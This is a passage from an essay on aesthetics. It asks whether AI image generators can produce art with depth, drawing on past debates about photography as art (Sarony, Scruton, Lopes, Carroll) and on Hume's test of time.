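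They also cited an English case from the year before about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. The owners of a London studio had arranged the sitting and sent an employee to take the picture. The court held that the employee was its author, because he had positioned the players and formed the picture. That reasoning counts against treating someone who gives an image generator a short request as the author, since the studio owners had also arranged for a picture that somebody else composed.

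The ruling settled who could own a photograph, but museums took much longer to treat photographs as art. London's South Kensington Museum, now the V&A, collected them from the 1850s. The Museum of Modern Art in New York, however, opened its photography department only in 1940, about a century after the first practical processes became public. Tate, the British national collection of modern art, appointed its first photography curator in 2009.

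Many photographers had tried to win respect by making their pictures look like paintings or etchings, with soft focus and heavy work on the print. Eastlake describes the scandal when Sir William Newton told the Photographic Society that a slightly blurred picture could be more beautiful. Later photographers, such as Paul Strand and Edward Weston, won admiration for sharp pictures that did not imitate painting. The sharpness Eastlake disliked in 1857 had become one of photography's strengths.

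### Scruton's argument from causation

The English philosopher Roger Scruton revived the case against photography as art long after museums had accepted it. *Photography and Representation* (Scruton, 1981) compared an "ideal" painting with an "ideal" photograph, simplifications meant to isolate how each kind of picture relates to its subject. Scruton knew that real photographers also do things the ideal leaves out.

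A painting shows what the painter intended, so it can show a man who never existed, or a real man as he never looked. An ideal photograph shows whatever was in front of the lens. If it shows a man, he existed and looked roughly like that when it was taken.

Scruton concluded that a photograph cannot express a thought about its subject. In his view, people who call a photograph beautiful are admiring the thing in it. A painting of a martyrdom can be serene, as Mantegna's *Crucifixion* is, but he thought a photograph of a real martyrdom could only horrify, because the viewer knows it happened.

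One objection is that photographers choose their viewpoint, light and moment. Scruton answered by imagining an empty frame in a street, which someone moves until an ugly tower is out of view and the remaining buildings harmonise. Moving the frame takes skill and taste, but the person looking through it still sees the street, not a representation of it.

He made the same argument about fiction. In his view, a photograph of a model posed as Venus is a photograph of a representation that the photographer completed before pressing the shutter. Sarony's case fits this description well, because most of the choices on the court's list concerned what stood in front of the camera.

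Scruton also argued that one can ask "Why?" about every visible feature of a work of art. A portrait painter includes each wrinkle for a reason, whereas a photograph shows wrinkles because the sitter has them. In Scruton's view, a photographer who retouches them has become a painter. This makes his conclusion very hard to refute, because any photograph controlled enough to express a thought no longer counts as pure photography.

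### Replies to Scruton

Some philosophers reply that Scruton misdescribed how people make photographs. Phillips, in *Photography and causation*, argues that Scruton did not take the causal process seriously enough. *The New Theory of Photography* (Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues, 2018) explains that Phillips separates the moment when a surface records light from everything that follows. The recording alone is not a picture anyone can see. A person or machine must still develop and print it, so decisions at those stages are part of photography, not painting added afterwards.

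The philosopher Diarmuid Costello uses Lee Friedlander's photographs of flower stems in vases to show that a photograph need not copy everything in front of it. Friedlander kept only a shallow part of the scene in focus. An extra stem at the back would have made no difference to the picture unless he had noticed it and decided to change the focus.

Dominic McIver Lopes, another philosopher, rebuilt the sceptical case as a chain of premises and denied each with a different kind of photography.

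| Sceptic's premise | Photography that Lopes sets against it |
|---|---|
| A pure photograph depicts only by recording features of a scene, whatever the photographer believes | "Lyric" photography, which makes the process itself a theme, such as Richard Mosse's war pictures on infrared film |
| Such a picture cannot interest people as the expression of a thought | "Cast" photography, which uses the thing in front of the camera to depict something else |
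| A picture is representational art only if it can interest people in that way | The classical tradition, which shows the world as people don't see it directly |
| Photography is an art only if some pure photographs are representational art | Abstract photography, whose appeal doesn't lie in what it depicts |

The sceptic's argument needs all four premises, so one good counterexample is enough to defeat it. The classical counterexample seems the strongest because it doesn't require the photographer to control every detail. A photograph can freeze a movement too fast to see or flatten a street into a pattern. Viewers can care about these effects, which they would not have seen by looking at the scene itself, and this weakens Scruton's comparison of a photograph to an empty frame.

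Lopes defines a photograph broadly, as any image made by a process that starts from recorded light. Paloma Atencia-Linares objects that a photocopied handout with doodles in the margin would qualify. Lopes accepts that photocopies are photographs, but says the objection confuses a technology with an art. He defines an art as a social practice in which people use a technology and judge the results by shared standards, so one technology can support several arts and many uses that are not art.

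If that is right, one would have to look at what people do with a generative model and how they judge the results to settle whether it could be an artistic medium. Examining the model alone would not be enough. A practice with demanding standards could then exist alongside any amount of slop, just as art photography exists alongside passport photos.

### Whether each medium has its own limits

The claim that generative models cannot produce depth is a form of medium specificity, the theory that the materials of each art determine what it can do well. PhilPapers' *Medium Specificity in Film* traces the theory to the 18th-century German critic G.E. Lessing, who compared painting with poetry. Early film theorists such as Rudolf Arnheim later used it to argue that cinema was more than filmed theatre.

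The American philosopher Noël Carroll rejects the theory in *Engaging the Moving Image* (2003). He argues that if a supposed law about what a medium can do is a prediction, a single good work that breaks it proves it wrong. If the law's defender refuses to count such works as proper examples of the medium, the defender has assumed what needed proving. Carroll says the theory also fails because most arts use many media. Painters use oils, watercolours and acrylics, and artists in several fields work with their fingers.

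In *Cinematic artwork as a singularity*, an interview with Araujo and Ramos (2017), Carroll gives the example of the critic Siegfried Kracauer, whose theory of film led him to dismiss Alfred Hitchcock's achievements. Carroll proposes judging each work by whether its methods serve its purposes. For example, *Battleship Potemkin* aims to rouse revolutionary feeling, so a critic would ask whether its fast cutting helps.

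The same dilemma faces anyone who says that AI can't make deep art. Suppose someone produces an excellent picture by giving an image model 500 instructions. A critic who replies that the depth came from the person and not from the AI has made the claim true by definition. Every medium, including paint, would fail that test, because none has depth of its own.

Carroll's argument has limits, though, because some tools do rule things out. Nobody can play a melody on a car horn with one note. An image generator has a far wider range and can produce an enormous variety of pictures. But a machine that printed random letters could in principle produce *Hamlet*, and nobody would call it a good medium for drama. A good medium must let a person steer it towards what they want, and how well a tool does this depends on its design and can change.

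A medium can also have tendencies that are not fixed laws. Balotskiy names the philosopher Berys Gaut as a present-day defender of medium specificity, the view that a medium's distinctive properties help to explain and evaluate works. This weaker claim is compatible with much of what Carroll says. An AI model's habit of writing about lighthouses helps explain why a story feels stale, even if a patient writer could avoid it.

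In an essay of the 1930s on art and mechanical reproduction, the German critic Walter Benjamin thought that copying weakened a work's "aura", the authority it has as a unique object with its own place and history. He also complained that people had argued about whether photography was an art without asking whether it had changed what art is. A generated picture has no unique original, but neither does a photograph that exists in many equal prints, so the loss of aura can't by itself rule out depth.

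### The test of time

Critics who disagree about a new work often leave the matter to posterity. David Hume explained why in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". His example was Homer, whom people admired in ancient Athens and still admired in the Paris and London of Hume's day. Fashion, envy or a powerful friend can make a poor work famous for a while. Those influences disappear over centuries and across countries while the work stays the same, so lasting approval probably has something to do with the work.

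In *The Test of Time* (1982), the philosopher Anthony Savile set stricter conditions than being remembered. People must keep giving the work their attention over a long period, understand it in a suitable way, and do so because it has a real place in their lives and culture. William McGonagall's poem about the Tay Bridge disaster has lasted since the 1880s, but it would not pass because people mostly read it to laugh at how bad it is.

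Lasting approval is good evidence that a work has depth, but being forgotten tells us little either way. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 works have depth, and each of those has a 10% chance of still being valued after a century, compared with 0.1% for each of the others.

| After a century | Works with depth | Other works | Share with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still valued | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |
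| Forgotten | 90 | about 9,890 | about 0.9% |

In an invented example, 1% of works have depth, and 90 of the 100 deep works are lost. A work that survives has about a 50% chance of having depth, while one that disappears still has a 0.9% chance. Survival raises the probability of depth much more than disappearance lowers it whenever most deep works are lost and shallow ones seldom last.

Much of what survives does so by accident. Sophocles wrote more than 100 plays, and only seven survive complete. Vivian Maier, who worked as a nanny in Chicago, took more than 100,000 photographs that almost nobody saw. They became known only after an auction house sold the contents of her storage lockers in 2007. Publishers, teachers and curators also decide which works later audiences can admire, so the influences Hume hoped time would remove can last for centuries.

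Some other art that critics dismissed has also gained respect over time. In his 1939 essay "Avant-Garde and Kitsch", the American critic Clement Greenberg attacked commercial culture as formulaic, mechanical and parasitic on real art. Kommers and colleagues say his description of kitsch would fit AI slop well. They also point out that two of his targets are now respected in American culture. The popular songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's songwriting trade, are now known as the "Great American Songbook", and the illustrator Norman Rockwell has his own museum.

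The songs are a better example than Rockwell's pictures because jazz musicians have returned to them for decades and kept finding new things to do with them, which is close to what depth means. A museum shows that people still like Rockwell's pictures, but perhaps out of nostalgia. The Songbook is a small selection from a huge number of songs, most of which nobody sings any more, so Greenberg may have been right about the typical song and wrong about the best ones.

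The art curator Francesco D'Isa makes a similar point about all culture. He says that most of it has "always been slop" and that people remember only a few works among many dull and derivative ones. This is a good reply to anyone who judges AI by its average output, but it doesn't show that any AI output is worth remembering, and it doesn't account for how much easier bad work has become to make.

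### How far the comparison with AI holds

Photography's success shows that a confident dismissal of a new medium can be wrong, but not that every new medium succeeds. People who cite photography tend to choose precedents that succeeded. Holography also attracted artists and excitement, and a Museum of Holography opened in New York in 1976, but the museum closed in 1992 and few people now consider holograms a major art.

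Defenders of AI art can accept that photography's success doesn't guarantee the same for AI, because they only need to show that depth is possible. Critics who make the strong claim hold that depth is impossible in this medium, often because a machine does the work. If that argument failed against photography, critics need to add something to it before it can succeed against AI. Holography's failure doesn't strengthen the argument, since a medium can fail because it is expensive or awkward to display.

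A related objection is that people who judge photography by its famous pictures, and overlook the billions of forgettable ones, will overrate a new medium's chances. But critics often make the same mistake against AI when they compare today's typical generated picture with photographs that have been selected over a century. It would be fairer to compare the best work from each medium's early years.

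By that comparison, photography did well quickly. Hill and Adamson began working together in 1843, four years after photography became public, and museums still prize their portraits. Eastlake, though wrong about where the medium was heading, rightly admired the small early portraits of Scottish Free Church ministers, almost certainly theirs, and compared them to Rembrandt.

Good AI image generators have been public for about four years, so the best early work made with them may already exist. If it does, it will be harder to find than Hill and Adamson's portraits were, because there are far more pictures to search. The difficulty of naming a masterpiece is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but that evidence gets stronger each year that critics and curators look and find nothing.

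The most serious difference is that a generator can compose the picture, whereas even a careless photographer has to stand somewhere and point the camera at something. Someone who types "portrait of Oscar Wilde" gets a pose, a costume, draperies, lighting and an expression, which are almost exactly the choices that made Sarony an author.

The best reply is that a generator can supply the composition but doesn't have to, since newer tools let a person revise a picture part by part. Photographers also accept much that they didn't choose, and some admired ones have shot quickly on busy streets and chosen the pictures later. This reply is strong for people who work that way, but it doesn't apply to someone who types four words and accepts the result.

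An image generator avoids Scruton's main objection to photography, because it can show Venus without a model and its picture of a man need not show any particular man. But it does worse than a photograph on his question "Why?" A viewer who asks why a photographed hand has a scar can at least be told that the hand had one, while a viewer who asks why Allen's hall contains the number of figures it does can be told that Midjourney drew them and he kept them.

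Eastlake's remark about historical interest explains why this matters. A photograph contains facts that the photographer never noticed, and later viewers can discover them. A playbill in an old street photograph advertised a real performance, but a playbill in a generated street scene records no performance, and a viewer who studies it learns mainly what playbills tend to look like in the training images.

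Generated pictures lack one source of depth that photographs have, a record of real things, but paintings often lack it too. An invented playbill in a painting can reward attention because the painter put it there for a reason. A person using a generator could do the same by specifying the playbill, or by noticing an accidental one and building the picture around it. Any details they never considered would be neither chosen for a reason nor recorded from life, so a generated picture probably needs more deliberate work than a photograph to reward the same close attention.
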